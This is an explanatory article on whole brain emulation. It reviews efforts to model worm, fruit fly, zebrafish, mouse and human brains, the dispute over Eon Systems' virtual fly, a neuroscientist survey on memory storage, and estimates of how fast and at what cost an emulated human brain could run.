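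Even a complete recording of neural activity might not show which neurons drive which. If two neurons always fire together, the first may be driving the second, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can find out by making the first neuron fire and watching the second. One method, optogenetics, uses genes to give chosen neurons light-sensitive channels, so that light can switch them on or off. This works in small animals, but nobody could do it to every neuron in a person, so most of the numbers for a human emulation would have to come from the scan.

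There is some evidence that a scan can reveal a synapse's strength. In 2021 Holler and colleagues recorded signals between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, examined the tissue under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size, which is visible in a scan, reliably predicts its strength. But strength is only one property, and size doesn't reveal how it will change with experience.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) proposes extending this approach with a "compiler", software that would estimate a circuit's missing numbers from detailed images with the important molecules labelled. Researchers would test the resulting model by disturbing the circuit in ways not used to build it and checking whether the model predicted the response. This is a better test than matching recorded activity, because a model with the wrong settings can often match it too.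 Researchers could practise on organoids, small clumps of lab-grown human neurons, by filming their activity and then slicing and scanning them.

Machine learning could help by estimating specific numbers within a model that keeps the real wiring. Ila Fiete of the McGovern Institute sees promise in early studies that do this, but says the challenge is extending it to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. More radically, machine learning could let researchers skip most of the biology. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested filming a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors and training an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's settings from brain scans.

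Filling gaps by training can make an emulation more useful without making it more like the person, because training finds settings that work, which may not be the settings the person had. Suppose engineers can't tell from a scan how a woman's brain selects which memories to keep overnight, so they train a substitute until the emulation has a good memory. The emulation may keep different memories from the ones she would have kept, and over the years it would become someone else. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who took part in the davidad discussion, had a similar worry that networks trained to imitate brain activity might match a person in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in new ones.

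This objection is strong when engineers train the model only on behaviour. It is much weaker when software estimates something measurable, such as the strength of a synapse, because researchers can check the estimates against real tissue.

It is harder to know when the model is complete. Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience on a circuit of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms in a lobster's stomach. Researchers have known its wiring and studied it for decades, but still can't fully explain how it works. If a model of a less familiar circuit gives the wrong result, they may not know whether one of its numbers is wrong or a whole process is missing. Byrnes concludes that emulation will require understanding what the brain's circuits are for, whereas Hanson expects understanding the individual cells to be enough.

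### Do neuroscientists think that structure stores memory?

All of this work assumes that a preserved brain still contains the person's memories. The best evidence comes from operations in which surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain's electrical activity ceases. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, reports that this has no major effect on patients' long-term memories or personalities. Those memories must therefore survive in something more lasting than electrical activity. But the cooled brain keeps its molecules as well as its wiring, so the operations don't show that a connectome alone would be enough.

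*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, of whom 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 were listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Of these, 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly through lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than through finer molecular details. Only 45.6% agreed that it would be possible in principle to read even one specific memory from a static map of the whole brain, including its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed. Many thought that researchers would also need recordings of activity or information about the animal's experiences.

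Participants also estimated the chances of success with a brain preserved under ideal conditions:

| What might be possible in theory | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| An emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory, using activity recordings only from other members of its species | 40% |
| The same, with detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

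The second row is closest to what a human emulation would involve, since nobody can record all of a person's neurons. The answers behind the 41% in the first row clustered around 10% and 75%, so 41% wasn't a typical opinion. The memory specialists' median was lower than the others', 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to finish the survey. Some respondents described their answers as speculation. The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists disagree, but it can't show which group is right.

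### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that hormones and neuromodulators undermine the whole case for emulation. For him, the appeal of emulation is that engineers could copy a mind without understanding it, by copying the brain's wiring, but a map of that wiring (a connectome) leaves these chemicals out. Testosterone affects aggression, and drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections. A copy of the wiring might therefore lack the original's energy or patience. Mandelbaum adds that it might have no motivation, and that a mind without desires might not have beliefs either.

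He thinks this leaves supporters of emulation with two options. They can accept that consciousness depends on the brain's actual biology, in which case software can't have it. Or they can say that the mind depends on what the brain's parts do, but the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. Emulation would then require far more data, perhaps down to individual molecules, and would no longer look realistic.

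The first option is a claim about consciousness, which more data could not settle. The best reply to the second is that emulation has always meant copying more than the wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom ask for all the relevant properties of the brain, which can include chemicals without the model having to follow each molecule. In the earlier example, the neuron's resistance depends on thousands of ion channels, but the model only has to include their combined effect.

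The extra data may also be manageable. Tracking 500 chemicals separately in every cubic millimetre of a human brain would add about 600 million numbers to a model, compared with more than 100 trillion synapses. Using cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide would raise the total to 600 billion, still under 1% of the number of synapses. Hormones such as testosterone come mostly from the rest of the body, so a simulated body could supply them. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap on preserving people, says that an emulation need not capture every atom, although researchers disagree about how much detail it needs.

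Mandelbaum is right that progress in mapping connections is a poor measure of progress towards emulation. But his strongest examples also suggest that a fairly coarse model could capture part of a drug's effect, since a drug can calm someone by changing the level of one chemical across much of the brain. Predicting how each cell responds is harder. Many of the receptors involved set off chains of reactions inside the cell that can change how it fires, how it learns or which genes it uses. Byrnes points out that researchers might have to work out those chains by experiment for every type of neuron that has them.

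## What has been emulated so far?

Researchers have built working models of worm, fly and fish brains, and each reproduces a few behaviours or some of the animal's brain activity. Nobody has yet shown that such a model works as the real brain does across the animal's full range of behaviour. Some models have as many neurons as a human brain, but they don't contain any particular person's wiring.

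### The worm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. It has about 300 neurons, laboratories can breed it cheaply, and a home computer can run a model of it.

OpenWorm, a project anyone could join, set out in 2011 to simulate a whole worm, from the ion channels in its cells to the bending of its body. The team had the wiring diagram, but biologists had made electrical recordings of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so it took many of the missing values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm could crawl. In the version the project described in 2018, its neurons drove its muscles but received no signals from its body, so it couldn't turn towards food or react to an obstacle.

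BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added that feedback. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and body and models 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, dividing each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. Sensory input affects the virtual worm's neurons, which drive 96 muscles, and the worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. When the team deleted the synapses, the network's activity changed completely and the worm had trouble moving forward.

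Most of BAAIWorm's parameter values are still guesses. The team checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest based on their function. Software then adjusted the synapses until the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together about as much as it does in living worms. Many different settings could produce that match, so the model may crawl correctly through mechanisms that differ from a real worm's. It also has fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so it isn't even a minimal brain emulation.

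The worm's 300 neurons have been hard to emulate partly because most of them don't seem to spike. They pass on smoothly varying voltages, so a modeller has to know how each cell's output changes over its whole range of inputs, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of few of these cells. The largest set of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head, at fewer than two images a second for 16 minutes per worm.

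The wiring diagram is also a poor guide to where signals go. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found no worm simulation that included them.

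Worms also differ from one another more than people often assume. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. A model that combines one worm's wiring with other worms' activity therefore doesn't represent any individual worm, and nobody knows how much that matters.

Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extrapolating from how the errors shrank with more data suggests that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Another group proposed in 2023 to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. That is a lot for one laboratory but not for a well-funded institute, so the problem is partly organisational. Many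 groups study the worm, but none has all the necessary skills and equipment, and they don't collect their data in a common format.

### The fruit fly

The fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but its models have passed better tests. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain. They used the simple leaky integrate-and-fire model and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. A connection's strength depends on how many synapses it contains, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neuron's chemical signal, as identified by software.

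The team tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

They then tested the model's predictions in living flies. In the largest test, the model predicted which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis if activated. It picked 11 types, and 10 of them did so when the researchers activated them with light. Four of the 95 types it ruled out also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false positive.

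Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were right, or 84% without the large test. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when the wiring was correct. This is good evidence that the result depends on the real wiring.

The model predicted that a group of fly taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Researchers had previously suspected that these neurons instead attracted flies to weak salt.

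The model was wrong about a type of neuron called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. This is probably because neurons in the model stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect. Many real neurons fire all the time, and a cell can send a signal by quieting them. The model was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which appears to rely on neuropeptides, and the model leaves those out. It also leaves out hunger, learning, the shapes of neurons, and the electrical junctions that join some cells directly.

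The tests covered only feeding and antenna cleaning. Even strong sugar input activates just 455 of the model's neurons, so 91% accuracy on these circuits is weak evidence of how well the model would simulate the rest of the brain during courtship or flight.

Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They combined wiring data from two sets of electron-microscope images and, because the circuit repeats across the eye, extended the wiring to about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. The wiring data determined which cells connect, and training determined 734 other parameters, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. The team trained the network to detect which way things were moving in scenes from an animated film.

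The model's cells developed many of the properties that biologists had measured in flies, even though the team didn't train it on recordings of brain activity. Some cells responded only to things getting brighter, and others only to movement in one direction. The match got much worse when the team removed the correct wiring or the distinction between excitation and inhibition. The study has no single accuracy score comparable to Shiu's 91%. The model describes a typical fly's visual system, since its numbers came from training and its columns are copies of a template.

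### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks around a sandy arena, stops to clean dust off its antennae, finds some banana and eats it, while dots flicker in a picture of its brain. On 8 March Eon's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Millions of people saw the posts.

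According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, the team built the fly by combining three existing models: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints. (Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.) Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and uses that response to move the body.

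Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the simulated fly's joints based on signals from the brain model. In a living fly, over a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, which turns them into movements. Eon's program reads a handful of these neurons. One sets the walking speed, two types steer, and others start the grooming. Eon compares this approach to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

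The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. It described the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. In the same post, the team listed hunger, hormones and learning among the things largely missing, and warned against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour. Andregg had mentioned in the announcement that the fly couldn't form long-term memories.

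Andregg gave no source for the 91%, but it is almost certainly from Shiu's 2024 study. That study used a model without a body, and 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming circuits were correct. The figure doesn't mean that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time, and Eon's technical post reports no such measurement.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload "unless you had damn good evidence". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that he later accused Eon of trying to steal a victory that belonged to future scientists. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's first comment.

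The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body could hide the brain's failures, because a body that can already walk and groom can turn almost any signal into fly-like behavior. The arena makes this worse. At each moment there may be only one sensible thing to do, such as grooming when there is dust or eating when there is food, so a short list of rules could produce much the same video.

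Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained a network between them until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might also produce a walking fly.

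The experiment doesn't exactly match Eon's fly. The Transmitter says Eon used the same training method, deep reinforcement learning, to join the pieces, but Eon's post describes connections set by hand and a walking controller trained by imitation. If the post is right, no trained network translated the brain's signals, though a trained controller still moved the legs. Reviewers of Brunton's preprint, *The digital sphinx*, also found gaps. The team hadn't tried a random network or shuffled wiring, and one reviewer noted that the worm's brain produces rhythms for crawling, which might help with walking.

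Shiu largely conceded the point about the name, telling The Transmitter that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. That seems fair. Running a brain model and a body in a loop is useful engineering, and other researchers can now test ways of connecting the two. But nearly all the evidence that the brain model resembles a fly's brain comes from the 2024 study, and the video added very little to it.

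### After the complete male fly map

One of the biggest gaps in Eon's fly was the nerve cord, because the female map that Eon used covers only the brain. The male map published in September 2026 includes the nerve cord, so a model based on it could in principle replace much of the ready-made walking software with the fly's own circuits. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the map, also links it to continuing work on fish and mice. Companion papers use the map to study particular circuits involved in vision, taste and social behaviour. In addition to the map, a full model would need the muscles, the sense organs in the legs, and the electrical properties of the cells.

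### The zebrafish

Young zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can film activity in most of the brain. Models of the zebrafish brain have therefore relied more on recorded activity than on wiring.

Vishwanathan and colleagues used the wiring of one fish's brainstem to model about 3,000 neurons in a circuit that holds the eyes still. They correctly predicted how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another team built a simulated fish, and then a robot, that could hold its place in a current by watching the scene drift past. Each "neuron" in that simulation stands for the average activity of a whole group, so it simulates the fish's behaviour rather than its individual neurons.

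The most promising fish for emulation is the one recorded for ZAPBench, a public test of how well models predict brain activity. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes, then preserved its brain to map the wiring. With that map, a model could use both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. Worm researchers have never had both from one animal for a whole brain. But the recording captures only about one image a second, which is far too slow to show spikes.

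### Mice and humans

Mammal brains are too large for anyone to have mapped one completely, so detailed models of mouse cortex usually generate connections from statistical rules, such as how often one type of cell connects to another at a given distance. The result may be a reasonable model of mouse cortex in general, but it doesn't copy any particular mouse's cortex.

Stanford Medicine (2025) described a "digital twin" of part of one mouse's visual cortex. The twin is an artificial network trained to predict how the mouse's neurons respond to what it sees. It could also predict the locations, types and connections of thousands of these neurons from their activity, and the researchers checked these predictions against electron-microscope images of the same tissue. This is evidence that activity reveals something about structure, but the network doesn't contain the mouse's synapses and covers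 only a small part of the brain.

The largest human model has up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* reports that its activity closely matched brain scans of a person at rest and that it could respond to images in a visual task. But the model has less than half as many synapses as even the low estimate for a human brain, and its wiring could not be copied from a real brain because no map exists of which neuron connects to which. These scans measure oxygen in the blood, which reflects the combined activity of many thousands of neurons at each point. A vast number of different wirings would produce the same scan, including those of people with completely different memories.

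Other models are personal but very coarse. In November 2026 an international team published "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people from 16 countries, Science and Technology Daily reported. Each twin divides the brain into 90 regions, which average nearly a billion neurons each, and the team adjusted the twin's settings until it reproduced that person's scan. The twins revealed differences between healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease and other disorders. A model with 90 parts can't hold someone's memories, but the twins may be useful in medicine. The team plans to test whether they can predict how a person's brain will change.

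The most ambitious new project is at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on 2 November that researchers there will spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people (about 140 hours each) and use it to train one AI model. Private donors, including the investor Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, are funding the project, and the university won't disclose the amount. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. A very strong magnetic resonance scanner shows where brain activity occurs, and a second machine measures the brain's magnetic fields to show when.

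The Transmitter reports doubts about both the project's scientific usefulness and its feasibility. The project's main limitation as a route to emulation is that scanners outside the head can't distinguish individual neurons, however many hours of data they collect. A good predictor of brain scans might still achieve the project's own aims, which are to help research and treat brain disorders.

Researchers quoted in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* propose judging brain models by the measurements they are built on instead of by their number of neurons. By that standard, the 2024 fly model is closer to an emulation than the human model with 86 billion neurons, because the fly model's connections come from a real brain.

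### What would a convincing test look like?

In a convincing test, the builders would fit the model to some recordings of brain activity, then give it new sights or smells and compare the activity of each of its neurons with recordings from the animal that they hadn't used. The error should be about as small as the difference between two recordings of the same animal in the same situation. ZAPBench sets aside one whole type of experiment for this purpose. The builders should also compare the model's score with those of simple alternatives, since answering "no" every time would have scored 87% on Shiu's largest test.

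The model should also produce the right behaviour in a body, with as little help from the body as possible. To test this, researchers could replace the model's wiring with shuffled or random wiring and change nothing else. If the virtual fly still walked and fed normally, the original wiring would explain little of its behaviour. Researchers would still need to compare the model's neurons with real ones, because a model can reproduce behaviour without matching the neurons closely. Cowley and colleagues trained a model to reproduce how male flies court females, using 459 pairs of flies, and its internal units had a correlation of only 35% with the neurons they were supposed to represent.

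A model is less likely to succeed by luck when it predicts the effects of disturbances, such as silencing a neuron or blocking a chemical. Shiu's predictions are the best example so far. The worm measurements of 23,433 pairs could be used to test any future model that wasn't built with them.

The last part is learning, which would rule out every frozen emulation, including Eon's fly. Male flies court less after females reject them, so a virtual male should too, and the change should last as long as it does in real flies.

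All of this could show that a model works like a fly, but not that it works like one particular fly. Flies are suitable for testing that too, because even genetically identical flies have their own habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, that last for days. Researchers could record one fly's habits, teach it to avoid a smell, then scan its brain and have the model built by people who don't know the habits or the smell. If the virtual fly turned the same way and avoided the same smell, and models of other flies didn't, that would be good evidence that the scan had captured some of what made that fly different from others.

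## How fast could an emulated mind run, and at what cost?

An accurate model of a human brain would probably run more slowly on today's computers than the person it came from. The simulation with 86 billion neurons described earlier took more than a minute to compute each second of activity. However, one rough estimate is that existing chips could reach about five times human speed, at $40,000 an hour. Speed-ups of thousands or millions, common in the older literature, would require very different machines.

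### The argument from fast components

Computer hardware is much faster than neurons. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while optical cables carry them at about 200 million metres a second. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through a billion or more cycles in that time. If every part of an emulation sped up by that much, it could think millions of times faster than we do.

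In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The passage also appears in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*.

Much smaller speed-ups would also matter. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month each year. He also describes a "speed explosion", in which fast-running researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation in even less time. This would continue until a slower step, such as building the computers, limited it.

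But the speed of the components sets only an upper limit on how fast an emulation could run. All the neurons in a brain work at once, while each chip in an emulation has to simulate millions of neurons and do hundreds of calculations for each. The computer is also much bigger than a brain, so its signals have farther to travel. A fast nerve signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in about 1.5 milliseconds, and light in a cable crosses a 100-metre data centre in about 0.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). The computer's signal travels two million times faster but arrives only about 3,000 times sooner, and any switches along the way would delay it further.

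Adding processors helps only with work that can be divided among them. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a program can be divided among n processors, it runs faster than on one processor by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 1% of the work has to be done in sequence, even a million processors can't make the program more than 100 times faster. Most of the work in a brain simulation divides easily among processors, but they have to keep exchanging spikes.

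### Arithmetic, memory and communication

The estimate of five times human speed comes from djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, who calculated it with help from an AI model. It assumes five-compartment neurons, synapses that can learn, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps.

Using figures from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, djbinder calculates that an emulation that updates every neuron and all 170 trillion synapses at every step would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain activity. Running it at human speed would require about 200,000 chips. But 98% of those operations are for synapses, and nearly all synapses are idle at any given step. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which would cut the total arithmetic by a factor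 of about 40 if neurons fire once a second on average, and by less if they fire more often.

The next limit is memory. The chips have to hold the state of every synapse, including the idle ones, which takes about 3.5 petabytes even in a compact format. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it all would take about 44,000 chips. The estimate of 20,000 assumes that engineers can delete roughly half the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work after those deletions, or what the person would lose.

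Finally, at a speed-up of N, the chips have to finish each step within 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes about 345 operations per step, so each chip has to do about 1.5 billion operations per step, which takes about 11 microseconds at its peak speed.

At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes 11 of those, which leaves 9 for updating synapses and sending spikes between chips, so the emulation might just keep up. At ten times human speed, each step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short to update even the neurons.

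At 100 times human speed, a step would last one microsecond. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a signal took a measured 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across the network of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. If every chip had to receive signals from the others before starting the next step, no number of chips could reach 100 times human speed.

Spikes also take time to travel in a real brain, which loosens that limit. If a spike takes a millisecond to get from one neuron to another, the computer has ten steps in which to deliver it. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average delay was about 76 steps. Their program sends urgent spikes first and the others while the processors are calculating. If communication were the only limit, a one-millisecond delay and a single hop through the network would allow a speed-up of about 900. Longer routes would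 reduce that figure, and engineers would have to keep neurons with shorter delays between them on the same chip.

### What would it cost?

At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. At five times human speed, each hour the emulation experienced would cost $8,000. If it still needed eight hours of sleep, a night's sleep would cost $64,000. Djbinder's full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

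The operator could run the emulation faster than five times human speed by renting more chips. With 40,000 chips, the neuron calculations would take under 6 microseconds, so ten times human speed might be possible at the same $8,000 per experienced hour. Beyond some point, communication would take up most of each step, and extra chips would add cost but little speed.

Sotala reports that Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would most likely need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second, and that $1 million would buy this much computing somewhere between 2019 and 2044. The 2019 date was too early even for the low end of the computing range. The supercomputer El Capitan can do 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but machines in that class typically cost about $600 million.

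Faster arithmetic alone will lower the cost less than people might expect. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says peak processing power has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that comes to about 240-fold for arithmetic but only 10-fold for memory speed and 5-fold for connections. Chips with more memory would help because fewer would be needed, but each would then have more neurons to update.

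### How much do the assumptions matter?

The table changes one assumption at a time. It counts only the neuron calculations, so the real speeds would be lower.

| Assumption changed | Calculation time per step | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (20,000 chips, five compartments, 0.1 ms steps) | 11 microseconds | 9 |
| 40,000 chips | Under 6 microseconds | 18 |
| Steps of 1 ms | 11 microseconds | 90 |
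| Point neurons, at 40 operations per millisecond | 0.13 microseconds | About 750 |
| 500 compartments per neuron | 1,100 microseconds | 0.09 |

Simpler neuron models make the biggest difference to speed and cost, but nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. Longer time steps are risky because a spike lasts only about a millisecond. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* compared one-millisecond steps with one-microsecond steps and found errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages over one simulated second. The errors tend to grow over longer runs.

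Uncertainty about the biology therefore matters more than uncertainty about the chips. By these calculations, an emulation using point neurons could run at hundreds of times human speed, while one with 500 compartments per neuron would run at less than a tenth of human speed on the same chips.

### How fast are existing simulations?

On 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the model in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is for the highest of these firing rates, and a resting brain would be closer to the lowest. A real emulation would also need more computation than this model, which treated each neuron as a single point, left out learning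 and signal delays, and had less than a third of the 170 trillion synapses in djbinder's estimate.

Djbinder's estimate of five times human speed is more than 300 times faster than the best of these results. Newer chips explain part of the gap, since each GPU in the simulation had only a fifth of the H100's memory. The estimate's assumption that chips work at peak speed explains another part. Feng and colleagues' program sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of its hardware's theoretical peak of about 2,200 quadrillion. If the chips in the example were that inefficient, the emulation would run at about a tenth of human speed.

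One reason for the low efficiency is that each spike sends the processor to unpredictable places in memory, so it spends much of its time waiting (*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, 2021). In that paper, better software cut the running time by up to half. *Digital Twin Brain*, a 2023 paper on the same human-scale project, reports that memory and communication, rather than arithmetic, limit the size and speed of such simulations. Updating neurons is more regular work, so 1% is probably too pessimistic for that part, but running at five times human speed would still require programs much more efficient than any shown at this scale.

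Feng and colleagues' simulation, from September 2026, is larger, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They don't report how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so we can't tell how fast it ran relative to a biological brain. Quadrupling the number of computers made the whole-brain model run about 3.8 times as fast. With a model half the size, efficiency on the full set of computers fell to 71%, because the calculations finished before the computers had finished exchanging data. An emulation running much faster than a biological brain would have the same problem.

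They also cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount by having the program generate each synapse from a random-number formula whenever it is needed, instead of storing it. This works because the model's connections are random draws from statistical rules and never change. A real person's connections would have to be stored, so results like this understate how much memory an emulation would need.

A 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex used more realistic neurons, each modeled as a tree of many compartments. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to UEC (2025), the Japanese university whose researchers helped lead the project. It ran on Fugaku, a supercomputer that GeekWire says can do more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. If the time grew in proportion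 to the number of neurons, Fugaku would take about three days to simulate one second of a human brain's activity.

### Chips designed to work like brains

Neuromorphic chips keep memory close to the circuits that use it, and many compute only when a spike arrives. This avoids much of the waiting that slows ordinary processors.

Engineers often test such hardware on a model of a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons. According to *NeuroRing* (2026), a neuromorphic machine called SpiNNaker ran the model at human speed in 2019. A later system of 432 reconfigurable chips ran it at four times human speed, and a single newer chip reached about 1.3 times human speed.

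The newer chip also used much less energy, at 21 billionths of a joule each time a spike crossed a synapse, compared with 783 for the larger system. At the newer chip's rate, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses, each active once a second, would use about 3.6 megawatts at human speed, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $360 an hour, so energy wouldn't be the main expense, although communication across a much larger system would add to that cost.

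The largest speed-ups so far are for the worm *C. elegans*. *Syn2Logic* (2026) describes software that turned the worm's connectome into a design for a reconfigurable chip, which ran about 5,600 times faster than real time. A custom chip, which nobody has made, would run about 12,700 times faster. Speed-ups in the thousands are possible when a whole nervous system fits on one chip, but the worm's 300 or so neurons already took up 87% of the chip's specialised arithmetic units. A human brain would have to be spread over a huge number of chips that send each other spikes.

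Neuromorphic machines are getting bigger. Intel's Hala Point can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so it would take about 1,300 of these machines to hold a human brain's synapses. Peddie's *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (November 2026) reported that a German supercomputing centre had installed a machine with 656,640 cores based on SpiNNaker's successor. The machine's maker is expanding into running AI models, so demand from AI companies could help pay for hardware that also suits emulation.

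### Could an emulation be compressed?

Engineers might be able to make an emulation much cheaper to run by replacing it with a smaller network that behaves the same way. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10¹⁵ operations a second could be enough to do what the brain does, which is hundreds of times fewer than djbinder's model needs. About 15 H100s can do that many, for $30 an hour. But Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to match the brain's abilities, and a network could do that without any particular person's memories.

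Researchers can compress a brain model by replacing groups of neurons with equations for their average activity. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) explains that they do this because detailed models take too much computation to run repeatedly with different settings, and that the challenge is to keep enough biological meaning. These averages can be good enough for studying how a drug affects the whole brain, but they would be a poor way to preserve someone's memories if those depend on which neurons connect to which.

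Another way is to run the full emulation and train a smaller network to imitate it. Training on the spikes in each brain region gives the smaller network a lot of information about how the original works. Training only on what the emulation says and does gives it far less, and by the definitions used earlier the result would be a simulation of the person.

Copying someone's next few seconds of behaviour is probably much easier than copying how she would change over several years. Suppose an emulated woman slowly forgives her brother after an argument. A network trained on her conversations this month might reproduce her anger perfectly but never her forgiveness. To check for this, engineers would have to run the full emulation long enough to compare the two. At $8,000 per experienced hour, emulating one year of her life would cost about $70 million.

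### What would it be like to run faster?

A faster emulation wouldn't feel faster to itself, because its thoughts and its sense of time would speed up together, but the outside world would seem slow. Bostrom imagines a mind at 10,000 times human speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a fall from an ordinary table would seem to last a little over an hour at that speed.

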